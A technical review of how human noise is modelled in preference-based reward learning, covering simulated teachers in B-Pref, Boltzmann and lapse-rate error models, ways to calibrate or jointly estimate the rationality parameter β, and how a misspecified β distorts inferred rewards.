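A widely used simulated person comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning tasks such as walking or pressing a button from comparisons between clips. By their account, earlier work had tested its methods on an ideal teacher, who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. They wrote a program with several adjustable flaws, and testing one method against a panel of such teachers has since become a common design. Given two clips, the program works through four steps:

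1. It adds up the true reward of each clip. If even the higher total is below a skip threshold, the teacher declines to answer and the learner discards the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, the teacher calls the clips equally good, and the learner receives a label of one half for each.
3. Otherwise the program draws a preference from the Boltzmann model with a chosen β. For this draw it can multiply the reward received k steps before the end by γᵏ, where γ is at most 1, so that a short-sighted teacher attends mostly to the end of the clip.
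4. It reverses the preference with probability ε, the lapse rate.

Lee and colleagues define six standard teachers, five of which differ from the ideal one in a single setting.

| Teacher | Setting | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always prefers the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mostly on near-ties |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives a wrong answer 10% of the time |
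| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Reports near-ties as ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives later steps more weight |

Changing one setting at a time isolates its effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single flaw may not describe a real person, and they suggest combining flaws. Combining discounting with Boltzmann noise requires recalibrating β, because discounting shrinks the gap between the clips' total rewards. If one fifty-step clip is better than another by 0.1 at every step, the gap is 5 without discounting and about 1 with γ = 0.9. At β = 1, the Myopic teacher therefore errs 27% of the time instead of 0.7%. Most of those errors come from the extra randomness, since a Myopic teacher with infinite β would always judge this pair correctly.

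The learner in B-Pref uses the logistic formula without a β, so its assumed value is 1 for all six teachers. This matches Stoc's β, but the learner also uses a function that keeps its reward for each step between −1 and 1. If the true reward varies by more than 2 between steps, the learner cannot reproduce it in the units that β = 1 requires. With the Oracle and Mistake teachers, the learner's noise model is wrong in any units. Lee and colleagues chose not to give the learner information about the type of teacher. They note that this could lead to poor inferences, and leave estimating the teacher's flaws to future work.

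Lee and colleagues tested two methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is their version of a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, which alternates between fitting a reward function to the answers and training the agent on it. PEBBLE, a later method, first lets the agent explore without any feedback, then reuses its past experience by relabelling it whenever the learned reward changes. They ran each combination ten times and measured the true reward the trained agent earned, relative to that of an agent trained on the true reward function.

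Both methods performed fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, and often badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal gave better results than Oracle. Those two teachers withhold some preferences but never choose the worse clip. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a learner less certain of every label, did not help with wrong answers.

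These results show that wrong answers can damage both methods, but not whether Boltzmann noise or mistakes at a constant rate do more harm. The Mistake teacher is set to flip 10% of its answers, but the Stoc teacher's flip rate depends on each task's reward units and clip length, so the two teachers may differ in how many errors they make as well as where. A fair comparison would set β separately for each task so that Stoc also flips 10%.

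### Boltzmann noise and constant mistakes

The table compares three simulated people who all have a flip rate of 20% on the four equally common gaps.

| | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann only, β = 0.97 | 38.1% | 27.5% | 12.6% | 2.0% |
| Constant mistakes only, ε = 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both, β = 1.22 and ε = 0.05 | 36.7% | 25.5% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

Boltzmann noise represents the difficulty of telling similar options apart. A constant lapse rate represents errors that have nothing to do with the options, such as pressing the wrong key, misreading which clip is on the left, or clicking through without looking. It also represents a data pipeline fault that swaps some labels.

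A learner can infer the size of a reward gap from how often a person makes Boltzmann mistakes, but if her error rate is constant, it can infer only the order of the options. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, and her only noise is a constant error rate of ε = 0.2. The log-odds of her answers are then 1.39 for all three pairs, but a logistic learner that fits A against B and B against C predicts 2.77 for A against C. No reward function fits all three pairs, whatever the learner's β, but adding a lapse term to its model would help.

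A simulation of real annotators should usually include both Boltzmann noise and constant mistakes. With Boltzmann noise alone, the simulated person almost never errs on easy questions. At β = 0.97 and a gap of 10, they err about once in 16,000 answers, and few annotators are that reliable over a long session. Constant mistakes alone are useful for testing how corrupted labels affect a method, but they make the person as reliable on a near-tie as on an obvious choice, which contradicts the repeat studies.

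To combine them, the experimenter can take ε from the error rate on questions with an obvious answer, then solve for β. A lapse reverses whatever the person would have answered, so it occasionally corrects a mistake. If the Boltzmann flip rate is f, the combined rate is

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon) f$$

With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the overall flip rate across the four gaps is 25.7%, which is less than the sum of the two separate rates, 29.6%. An overall flip rate of 20% with ε = 0.05 requires a Boltzmann flip rate of 16.7%, which corresponds to β = 1.22.

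Papers also differ in whether they define a lapse as a reversed answer or a random one. A program that reverses 10% of its answers adds twice as many errors as one that answers at random 10% of the time, because half of the random answers are right.

### Noise settings in three recent studies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Boltzmann-simulated answers as standard in tests of RLHF. Its method learns corrections to a hand-written reward function. In a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes, raising the simulated person's temperature from 1 to 1.1 did no harm, but raising it to 2 made the results worse.

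The size of these changes depends on the pair. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds of a correct answer, which lowers 90% accuracy to 75%, but 99% only to 91% and 60% to 55%. The study's example of a fall from 90% to 75% therefore applies to one size of gap between the options and is not the experiment's overall flip rate. At T = 1.1, a person who was right 90% of the time at T = 1 would still be right 88% of the time, so the test that showed no harm added little noise. The learner also kept its assumed β at 1, so at T = 2 the answers were less informative and the noise model was wrong, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

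Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a much larger simulation to study how the benefit of preference training grows with the number of comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the person and scored pairs of chatbot replies. In the noisy condition, the simulation drew each answer from the logistic function of the difference in scores, so β_sim = 1 in the reward model's units. (The β in the paper's formulas is a temperature, so a larger value means more noise.) The noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. If every pair had the same score difference, this flip rate would correspond to a difference of 0.68.

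A flip rate of 33.6% is above the range estimated from human data, which makes this a severe test. The rate also depends on the scale the reward model happens to use. A model that ranked replies the same way but gave scores twice as large would have produced fewer flips. The theory in the same paper avoids this dependence because its guarantee for noisy answers uses the ratio of the temperature to the standard deviation of the rewards.

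Aouad and colleagues drew each label once and kept it throughout training. Their learner was trained on each pair only once, but keeping labels fixed matters more when training makes several passes over the data. If the program redraws the answers on every pass, they gradually reveal the underlying probability. With a gap of 1 and β_sim = 1, a single answer is right 73% of the time, but the majority of 21 redrawn answers is right 99% of the time. A real dataset contains one answer per judgment, and further passes do not make that answer more accurate. An experimenter should therefore store the labels, use the same ones for every method being compared, and draw a new set only when repeating the whole experiment.

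Without noise, the best true reward the system could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same curve fitted the noisy results slightly less well. For the smallest learner, it explained 95.1% of the variation with noise, compared with 99.2% without, and a plain logarithm fitted the noisy results about as well (95.4%). These percentages measure how well the curves fit and not how much the noise reduced the reward.

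Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, simulated people who could also report a tie. Their learner shows two explanations of a step in a Sudoku or logic-grid puzzle and asks which is easier to follow. The simulated person is indifferent with probability

$$\exp(-\beta\,|\Delta|)$$

with β = 1, and there is a 10% chance of a wrong label whatever the gap. Here β controls how often she declines to choose, and the 10% supplies the wrong answers. The paper credits that allowance to the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, where it belonged to the learner's model of the person. Lee and colleagues describe the simulated teacher in that work as ideal.

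For gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, this rule gives ties 61%, 37%, 14% and 2% of the time. The gaps in the study varied far more, because the reward is a weighted sum of counts, such as the number of facts an explanation uses, and the simulated people's weights ranged from 0.01 to 100. If two explanations differ by one fact, the person calls them equal 99% of the time when the weight is 0.01 and practically never when it is 100. β = 1 therefore does not correspond to any particular level of indifference.

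Foschini and colleagues also tested 30 real people on Sudoku, and their answers can be used to set a realistic tie rate. In tests after 10 and after 50 training questions, participants had no preference between a learned explanation and the shortest one in 14% to 23% of comparisons. With the four gaps used above, β = 1.4 in the tie formula would give a rate of 20%. The real participants also had different preferences from the simulated people. The program took up to ten times longer to find questions for the simulated people, whose randomly drawn weights sometimes favoured complicated explanations. Those weights also determine the reward gaps, so unrealistic weights can make the noise unrealistic even when β comes from human data.

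## Choosing or estimating the noise the learner assumes

With a simulated person, an experimenter can copy β_sim into the learner. With real people there is no such number to copy, so the designer has to choose or estimate β_model. The table lists the options, roughly from least work to most. A designer can combine the last row with any of the others.

| Option | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
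| Leave β_model at 1 | Nothing | Means something different in every unit of reward |
| Fix a value by judgement | A guess at how often people err on a typical question | Nothing in the data corrects a bad guess |
| Calibrate on a known reward | Extra answers from people pursuing an assigned goal | Small samples; people may answer differently when the goal is not theirs |
| Infer β together with the reward | A fixed reward scale and questions with varied gaps | Cannot tell a noisy person from one with small reward gaps |
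| Use a separate β for each person or type of feedback | Enough answers from each, and one shared reward function | Differences in taste look like noise |
| Add a lapse rate | Some questions with obvious answers | Too high a rate throws away good evidence |

### Defaults and judgement

If the learner can freely rescale its rewards, leaving β_model at 1 only sets their units. Otherwise, the default fixes how accurately people are assumed to choose, sometimes at an absurd level. For example, if two routes differ by 10 minutes, β = 1 implies that a person picks the slower one about once in 22,000 choices when the reward is measured in minutes, but 46% of the time when it is measured in hours.

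Even so, the default is common. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that studies that do set a value often pick it by rule of thumb and use the same value for every type of feedback.

A designer who sets β by judgement does better to guess how accurate people's answers are and calculate β from that. If she thinks people would choose the faster of the two routes nine times in ten, β is ln(9)/10, or 0.22 per minute. Guesses of 80% and 95% would give 0.14 and 0.29, so a modest disagreement about accuracy changes β by a factor of two. Without a good estimate, the same paper advises underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

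### Calibrating on a known reward

The paper's own method replaces the guess with a measurement. The researchers tell a person which reward function to pursue, for example so many points for each colour of tile on a grid, and record her choices. The learner knows this function, r′, so it knows every reward gap, and β is the only unknown. In the simulations they used four randomly chosen reward functions and collected five answers for each. The estimate is the β that makes the answers most probable:

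$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_{i} \Big[\beta\, r'(c_i) - \log \sum_{c \in C_i} \exp(\beta\, r'(c))\Big]$$

Here c_i is the option she chose in question i, and C_i is the set of options she had. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the fitted β, a Boltzmann-rational person would on average earn the same total reward as the real person did.

Suppose all 20 questions are comparisons with a gap of 1, and the person gets 14 right. The formula then fits the logistic curve to an accuracy of 70%, which gives β̂ = ln(14/6), or about 0.85. With p for the accuracy, the standard error is

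$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\Delta^2\, p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{20 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.49$$

and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.8. At one end of that interval she is guessing, and at the other she is right 86% of the time. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take about 460 answers.

Better-chosen questions make the estimate of β more precise without requiring more answers. Each answer contributes Δ²p(1 − p) to the precision, which is greatest when β times the gap Δ is about 2.4, where the person is right 92% of the time. For β = 0.85 that means gaps of about 2.8, and 20 such questions would shrink the interval from ±0.96 to ±0.56. They also bring a new risk: an 18% chance that she gets all 20 right, which would make the maximum-likelihood β infinite. A prior on β avoids this.

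Even at the ideal gap, the standard error from 20 comparisons is about a third of β itself. With well-chosen gaps, that is enough to distinguish a β of 0.1 from a β of 1, but not 0.85 from 1. The paper's appendix reports a mean fitting error of 0.06 for comparisons but doesn't list the β values it averaged over. If that figure is the mean absolute error, 20 comparisons could achieve it only for β values of about 0.2 or lower. In the paper's simulations, however, a learner with the fitted β did about as well as one that used the true value, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from getting the order of magnitude right.

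The learner should also account for its uncertainty about β when it interprets answers. If it uses the single value β = 0.85, it treats an answer at a gap of 4 as 97% reliable, which corresponds to odds of thirty to one. If it averages over the whole range of plausible β values from the example, the reliability is about 90%, or odds of nine to one.

### Seven people in a coloured grid

The researchers then tried the method on seven people, aged 21 to 58, using five reward functions. Each function gave points for the colours of the tiles in a 10-by-10 grid, plus 250 points for reaching the goal square. For each function, each person answered five comparisons between paths and gave five demonstrations by steering a marker through the grid.

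The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The marker moved six steps a second and kept going in its last direction if she pressed nothing. The comparisons were easy because she had unlimited time, a picture of both paths, and a count of each path's steps on each colour.

For each of the five reward functions, the researchers fitted β to the person's answers about the other four, separately for each type of feedback, and then used the fitted values to infer the remaining one. The fitted values improved inference from demonstrations compared with β = 1 (p = 0.02 in a paired t-test). The improvement was clearer when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no detectable difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people had answered them almost perfectly and the noise level therefore mattered less.

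The study had only seven participants, who produced 35 trials. The researchers calculated the error bars as if these were 35 separate observations, although five come from each person and share most of their calibration data. If they did the same for the t-tests, the p-values are too small. Everyone also gave all the demonstrations before any comparisons, so practice may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Since the researchers built most of that difference into the interface, the study supports calibrating each type of feedback separately when one is much harder than another, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

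A more serious limitation is that participants were assigned reward functions for both calibration and testing, so they never pursued their own goals. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a β measured on an assigned goal applies to a person's own preferences, which is what a designer needs to know. The paper acknowledges that its method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head.

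Calibration with an assigned goal could overestimate or underestimate β. When the points and step counts are on the screen, comparing two options only takes arithmetic. Choosing between two chatbot replies requires a person to decide what she values, and she may be less consistent at that, in which case calibration overestimates β. But an assigned goal is also unfamiliar. Someone who forgets that blue is worth more than green will make mistakes she wouldn't make about her own tastes, and calibration then underestimates β. The paper cites a 2022 driving-simulator study in which this kind of calibration worked well, but acknowledges that it may be difficult elsewhere.

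A β measured per point on a grid also does not transfer to rewards in other units. The simulations avoided this problem by scaling every reward function to a vector of length 1.

### Inferring β together with the reward

The alternative is to treat β as one more unknown and estimate it from the ordinary answers. The learner keeps a joint posterior over reward functions and values of β:

$$P(r, \beta \mid D) \propto P(r)\,P(\beta) \prod_i \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,\Delta_i(r))}$$

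D is the set of answers, and Δ_i(r) is the reward gap in favour of the option the person chose in question i, under candidate reward function r. Summing the posterior over all values of β gives the learner's beliefs about the reward function by itself.

This can correct the mistake of the learner with a fixed list of candidates, which assumed β = 1 for a person with β = 0.5 and so favoured the wrong reward function. Suppose the true function puts route A ahead of B by 2 and B ahead of C by 1, while its rival makes both gaps 1, and the person answers 100 questions about each pair. The learner now considers β values of both 0.5 and 1, with equal prior probability. The rival with β = 1 fits the answers about A and B, but it predicts that the person will choose B over C 73% of the time, and the person does so only 62% of the time. The true function with β = 0.5 fits the answers about both pairs,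 and the learner typically favours the true function over its rival by about seven to one. If the person had compared only A and B, these two combinations of reward function and β would have fitted the answers equally well.

The learner can infer only the product of β and the reward gaps from the answers, so the scale of the rewards has to be fixed some other way. In the example, the list of candidates fixes it. Other learners fix it by constraining the weights, as in *The Missing Coefficients*. If only broad priors on β and the rewards set the scale, the posterior for β mostly reflects those priors, however many answers the learner receives.

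Economists face the same problem when they estimate attitudes to risk. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, uses maximum likelihood to estimate both a person's utility function, which describes how she values gambles, and the scale of a Gumbel error, which is 1/β. The method uses what the analyst already knows about the utility function's general form but assumes no particular formula for it. These utility functions have no natural unit, and analysts often assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The error then has a definite size relative to that range.

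Money can also serve as the unit. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, the choice formula includes both the planner's payment to a household and the household's cost. Once β is restored to the formula, the log-odds of accepting a change in electricity use are β × (payment − cost). Suppose a household accepts 27% of the time with no payment and 73% of the time for €2. The log-odds rise from −1 to 1, so β is 1 per euro and the cost is €1. Households answer from their own preferences, which avoids the main objection to assigned rewards, that people have to pretend to want something. The calculation assumes that a household values a second euro as much as the first.

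### Separate values for people and types of feedback

A single β for a whole group of annotators gives a careless person's answers the same weight as a careful person's. Using a separate β for each annotator requires only a small change to the learner's update rule, which then computes the likelihood of each answer with the β of the person who gave it. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* proves that such a learner's posterior converges on the true reward function if every teacher's β is positive and finite, because each answer, on average, adds evidence against any reward function that predicts different choices from the true one. The proof assumes that the learner knows the correct β values, and the paper notes that a real learner may not.

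Crowdsourcing platforms often measure reliability with test questions whose answers they already know. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate it without any. Their algorithm starts with rough values and alternates between two steps. Holding the rewards fixed, it updates each worker's β:

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

The sums run over worker s's answers. The gap d_i is positive if she chose the option with the higher current reward and negative otherwise. The weight κ_i is 1/4 when the model gives both options equal probability, and it shrinks as one option becomes more probable than the other. The algorithm then holds the β values fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the rewards, giving more weight to answers from workers with a high β.

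For the person who got 14 of 20 answers right at a gap of 1, repeating the first step with the rewards held fixed gives 0.80, then 0.842, then 0.847, and settles on ln(14/6), the calibration estimate. Normally, though, the rewards change as well. To stop the scale drifting, the algorithm shifts the rewards to average zero and rescales them to a root-mean-square size of 1, scaling the β values the opposite way.

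Shejole and colleagues also allow β to be negative, for workers who deliberately give wrong answers. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β then leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the learner needs a further assumption, such as that most workers are honest. In their model β runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for an ideal annotator, but even that annotator would choose the worse item about 20% of the time at a typical gap of 1.4 on the rescaled rewards.

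Each round of the algorithm raises the likelihood until it stops improving, though the resulting solution may not be the best overall. Shejole and colleagues report that the algorithm outperformed several existing methods on real and synthetic data and was highly robust to workers who answered at random or maliciously.

*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) also estimates rewards and reliability together without calibration data, because the ratios between trainers' β values can be inferred when the trainers share a reward function. In tests where agents built their policies from the learned rewards, the method outperformed learners that treated all trainers as equally rational.

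All these methods assume that everyone shares the same reward function. If a learner fits one ranking of restaurants to a vegan and a steak lover, both will look unreliable even if each answers perfectly according to their own tastes. If steak lovers are in the majority, the learner may give the vegan a negative β, treating her as if she were deliberately choosing the worse option.

Individual estimates also need a lot of data. With 20 answers per person, much of the variation between estimates is sampling error, so it helps to pull each one towards the group average. Suppose the group averages β = 1.2 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3. The person whose calibration gave 0.85, with a standard error of 0.49, should then get about 1.1, which is about a quarter of the way from the group average to 0.85.

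One person may also be reliable on some questions and not on others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) gave each of four simulated teachers a β that peaked at 1 in her area of expertise and fell outside it. They trained agents with PEBBLE on two tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. In one condition they chose the teacher for each question at random, and in the other the one with the highest β for that question.

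| Task | Random teacher | Highest-β teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
| Walking | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

The numbers are average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations. The walking result is convincing. The difference on the pole task is large but only about 1.7 standard errors, so it remains uncertain after five runs. In both tasks the program read each teacher's β directly from the simulator, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say is impossible with real people. The experiment therefore measures the largest benefit that knowing teachers' expertise could bring, but it doesn't test a way to estimate that expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring it from how a teacher's answers vary across similar questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a bias detector to set β for each comparison rather than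 for each teacher.

### Adding a lapse rate

A learner that models only Boltzmann noise has no good explanation for a slip on an easy question. The 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues allows for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which amounts to a lapse rate ε of 5% in the formula

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\Delta)}$$

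The lapse rate limits how much a single answer can change the learner's beliefs. If one candidate reward function scores A 10 points above B and another scores B 10 points above A, then at β = 1 without a lapse rate, a single answer shifts the odds between the two functions by a factor of about 22,000. With ε = 0.05, the factor cannot exceed 19, so a few correct answers can outweigh one mistaken click.

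Including ε in the model also makes the estimate of β less sensitive to a single mistake at a large gap. Suppose a person answers five calibration questions at each of the gaps 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. She makes two mistakes at the smallest gap and one each at gaps of 1 and 2, which gives a fitted β of 0.97. If one of the two mistakes at the smallest gap had happened at a gap of 4 instead, the fitted β would be 0.54, although her accuracy would still be 80%. With ε = 0.05 in the model, the same change lowers the estimate from about 1.1 to about 0.8.

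Estimating the lapse rate ε requires questions of varying difficulty. If every question has a gap of 1, an accuracy of 70% fits β = 0.85 with no lapses and infinite β with a 30% lapse rate equally well. Questions with obvious answers can distinguish these cases, but it takes many of them, since three mistakes in 100 such questions are compatible with any lapse rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

Setting ε too high also limits how much the learner can infer from a careful person's answers. At ε = 0.2, no answer can shift the odds by more than four to one. When annotators differ a lot, the learner can assume a separate error rate for each. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that Shejole and colleagues compare with their own, gives each worker a constant probability of reversing her answer and keeps β at 1 for everyone. It needs test questions with known answers to get started.

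### Response times and repeated questions

People tend to take longer over close decisions, so the time an annotator spends might indicate how reliable her answer is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues use response times and agreement between annotators as signs of how strong a preference is, but they warn that both are often noisy and confounded. A slow answer may mean that the options are nearly tied, that the text is long, or that the annotator took a break.

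Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not determine β. If the measure shows how likely the person is to repeat a choice, it gives β times the reward gap, which the learner could also estimate from many answers. The measure can still help because it gives the learner that product from one answer.

Repeated questions have the same limitation but are easier to interpret. If a person's errors are independent, we can calculate her accuracy on that kind of question from how often she gives the same answer twice, and the log-odds of that accuracy equal β times the gap. She doesn't need an assigned goal, because she judges by her own standard both times. The 80% accuracy estimated earlier from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to log-odds of 1.4, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0. That interval treats the 75 repeats as independent, although they came from only ten people.

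Repeated questions are most useful as a check on a β obtained in some other way. The designer uses the fitted model to predict how often each person will give the same answer twice, then asks some of the questions again. If people contradict themselves more often than predicted, the model assumes too little noise. If they contradict themselves less often, the result is harder to interpret, because they may be remembering their first answers.

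## What a wrong noise level does to the inferred reward

If a learner can rescale its rewards freely, a wrong β_model changes only their scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a theoretical paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, therefore describes the Boltzmann model as robust to any error in the temperature. If the candidate reward functions cannot be rescaled, a wrong β_model can change which candidate the learner favours, how sure it is, or both.

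### One mistake on an easy question

Suppose a person answers eleven questions and the learner considers two hypotheses. Under H1, which is true, the better option leads by 4 in one question and by 1 in each of the other ten. Under H2 she is indifferent every time, so each answer has probability 1/2. She gets the ten close questions right and the easy one wrong. Writing σ for the logistic function, the odds in favour of H1 are

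$$\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid H_1)}{P(\text{answers}\mid H_2)} = \frac{\sigma(\beta)^{10}\,\sigma(-4\beta)}{(1/2)^{11}}$$

The denominator is 0.00049 for both values of β_model. With β_model = 0.5, the numerator is 0.622¹⁰ × 0.119, or 0.00104, so the answers favour H1 by about 2 to 1. With β_model = 3, the numerator is 0.953¹⁰ × 0.0000061, or 0.0000038, so the same answers favour H2 by about 129 to 1. The table shows the effects of the right answers and the mistake separately.

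| β_model | Ten right answers multiply the odds of H1 by | The mistake divides them by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 to 1 for H1 |
| 1 | 45 | 28 | 1.6 to 1 for H1 |
| 2 | 288 | 1,491 | 5.2 to 1 for H2 |
| 3 | 630 | 81,377 | 129 to 1 for H2 |

A right answer can at most double the odds of H1, because H2 already gives it a probability of one half, so ten right answers can multiply the odds by at most 1,024. The penalty for the mistake has no upper limit and grows roughly as exp(4β)/2. Once β_model exceeds about 1.3, the mistake outweighs all her other answers combined. If she had made her mistake on one of the close questions instead, the learner with β_model = 3 would favour H1 by 63 to 1.

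A learner can also avoid this error without lowering β_model. Adding a lapse rate of 5% while keeping β_model at 3 changes the odds from 129 to 1 against H1 to 39 to 1 in its favour. A learner that gives equal prior probability to β = 0.5 and β = 3 ends up almost undecided, with odds of 1.07 to 1 for H1.

These answers are also unusual, since a person with β = 0.5 would get all ten close questions right less than 1% of the time. To see what happens on average, suppose H1 and H2 are equally likely beforehand, and β_sim is 0.5 when H1 is true. Over all possible sets of answers, a matched learner favours the wrong hypothesis 27% of the time. A learner with β_model = 0.1, five times too low, does so 29% of the time, and one with β_model = 2.5, five times too high, does so 42% of the time. Nearly all of the last learner's errors are in favour of H2, which it favours 82% of the time when H1 is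 true. Overestimating β pushes the learner towards reward functions with small gaps, because frequent mistakes are more likely under those functions.

### When only the confidence changes

If the two candidate rewards have equal gaps in opposite directions, a wrong β_model cannot change which one is more probable given the answers. Suppose A is ahead of B by 1 under one candidate and behind by 1 under the other, the candidates have equal prior probabilities, and the person picks A in six of ten answers. The four answers for B cancel four of the answers for A, so the odds that A is better are exp(2β_model). The probability that A is better is then 84.6% with β_model = 0.85 and 99.8% with β_model = 3.

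Both learners would choose A over B, so their regret on that choice is the same. But suppose a robot can make a permanent change that gains 1 if A is better and loses 20 if B is. If the robot assigns an 84.6% probability to A being better, the change has an expected value of −2.2, so the robot doesn't make it. At 99.8%, the expected value is +0.95, so the robot makes the change, even though the answers were split 6–4.

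### The gridworld simulations

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* measured the effect of a wrong β_model in simulation. The agent crosses the same kind of coloured grid as in the study with seven people. The values of the four colours form a unit vector, so the learner cannot rescale them. The learner keeps a posterior over 1,000 such vectors.

It receives five pieces of feedback of a single type, on randomly chosen questions. The feedback consists of demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or emergency stops, where the simulated person picks the point at which the robot should halt. The researchers compared a default learner that assumes β = 1, a fitted learner that uses a calibrated β, and an oracle that knows β_sim. Each learner averages the reward functions in its posterior and follows the best policy for that average. The score is a normalised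 regret:

$$\text{Regret} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{inferred}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each R is the true reward earned by the learner's policy, a random policy, or the best policy. A score of 0 means the learner did as well as if it had known the true reward function, and 1 means it did no better than moving at random.

When the simulated person was very noisy, so that β = 1 was an overestimate, the default learner had clearly higher regret than the fitted one, which nearly matched the oracle. When β = 1 was an underestimate, the three learners performed about equally well. This result is the basis of the paper's advice to choose a lower β when in doubt.

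Both learners received equally noisy feedback, so the comparison with the oracle shows that overestimation itself did harm. The evidence that underestimation is harmless is weaker. The assumed value stayed at 1 while β_sim varied, so underestimation occurred only when the feedback was good. A learner with good feedback can waste some of it and still find the right path. The experiment by Mikkola and colleagues on a crescent-shaped density has the same limitation.

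A second measure, the squared error between the inferred and true reward vectors, did rise when the learner underestimated β. The paper's explanation is that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. A more likely cause seems to be that averaging shrinks the inferred vector. Every candidate vector has length 1, but the average of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter, and a low β_model leaves more candidates plausible. Halving the true vector produces a squared error of 0.25 without changing the order of the colours or the ratios between their values. The shrinkage matters to a designer who needs the size of the rewards, for instance to weigh them against a cost in money.

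A better test of whether overestimating or underestimating β does more harm is to combine several assumed values with several true ones. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with demonstrations in gridworlds, using four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal. It trained its learner with every assumed value for every demonstrator, on 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. Slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it and, with few demonstrations, better than using the true value.

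That last result is odd, because a learner that has the right prior and noise model and computes its posterior exactly can't lower its expected regret by changing β_model. The advantage probably has another source, perhaps the method's approximate posterior or its score, which compares the probabilities that the demonstrator and learner give to the best action. The experiment supports modestly underestimating β for that method when there is little data, but it didn't test comparisons.

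### What the three propositions prove

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also offers three propositions to explain why underestimating β is safer. According to one, if the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β_model, so underestimating β would be safe with reliable people.

The proposition is false as stated. Its proof replaces the likelihood of the chosen option c with exp(β r(c)), leaving out the denominator, which sums over all the options. The proof also assumes that the true reward function assigns the person's choice at least as high a reward as any other reward function does, but we know only that it assigns her choice a higher reward than the alternatives.

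Restricting the weight vectors to length 1 doesn't fix this. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for a route's speed and 0.8 for its smoothness, and the two routes in each question differ only in speed, by one unit. At β_model = 1, the true reward function gives the faster route a 64.6% probability of being chosen, while a rival function with all its weight on speed gives it 73.1%. If the person picks the faster route in all 20 questions, the likelihood favours the rival by 12 to 1. But the rival function assigns a higher reward to a route that gains one unit of speed and loses one unit of smoothness, a trade the person would refuse.

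A weaker version of the claim still holds. As β_model goes to infinity, every reward function that makes all her choices uniquely best fits equally well, so the true one is among the best fits. At any positive finite β_model, the true weights fit best if there are many questions that vary the features equally in every direction. All weight vectors of length 1 then predict the same spread of gap sizes, and only the true one gets the direction of every gap right.

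*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning what they like and whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The simplest case is a person who never errs. The paper proves that an observer can learn to choose nearly as well as these people do, but that no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of their rewards.

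Another proposition is that the learner becomes more confident, or overconfident, as β_model increases. The proof covers only β_model = 0, where the answers change nothing, and the limit of large β_model, where they act as hard constraints. In between, confidence can fall as well as rise. In the eleven-question example, the learner is 68% sure of H1 at β_model = 0.5, undecided at 1.3, and 99% sure of H2 at 3. Confidence can rise and then fall even with one answer. If A's reward is higher by 1 under one candidate and by 2 under another, and the person picks A, the probability of the second candidate is 50% at β_model = 0, reaches 54.6% at 1, and returns to 50% in the limit.

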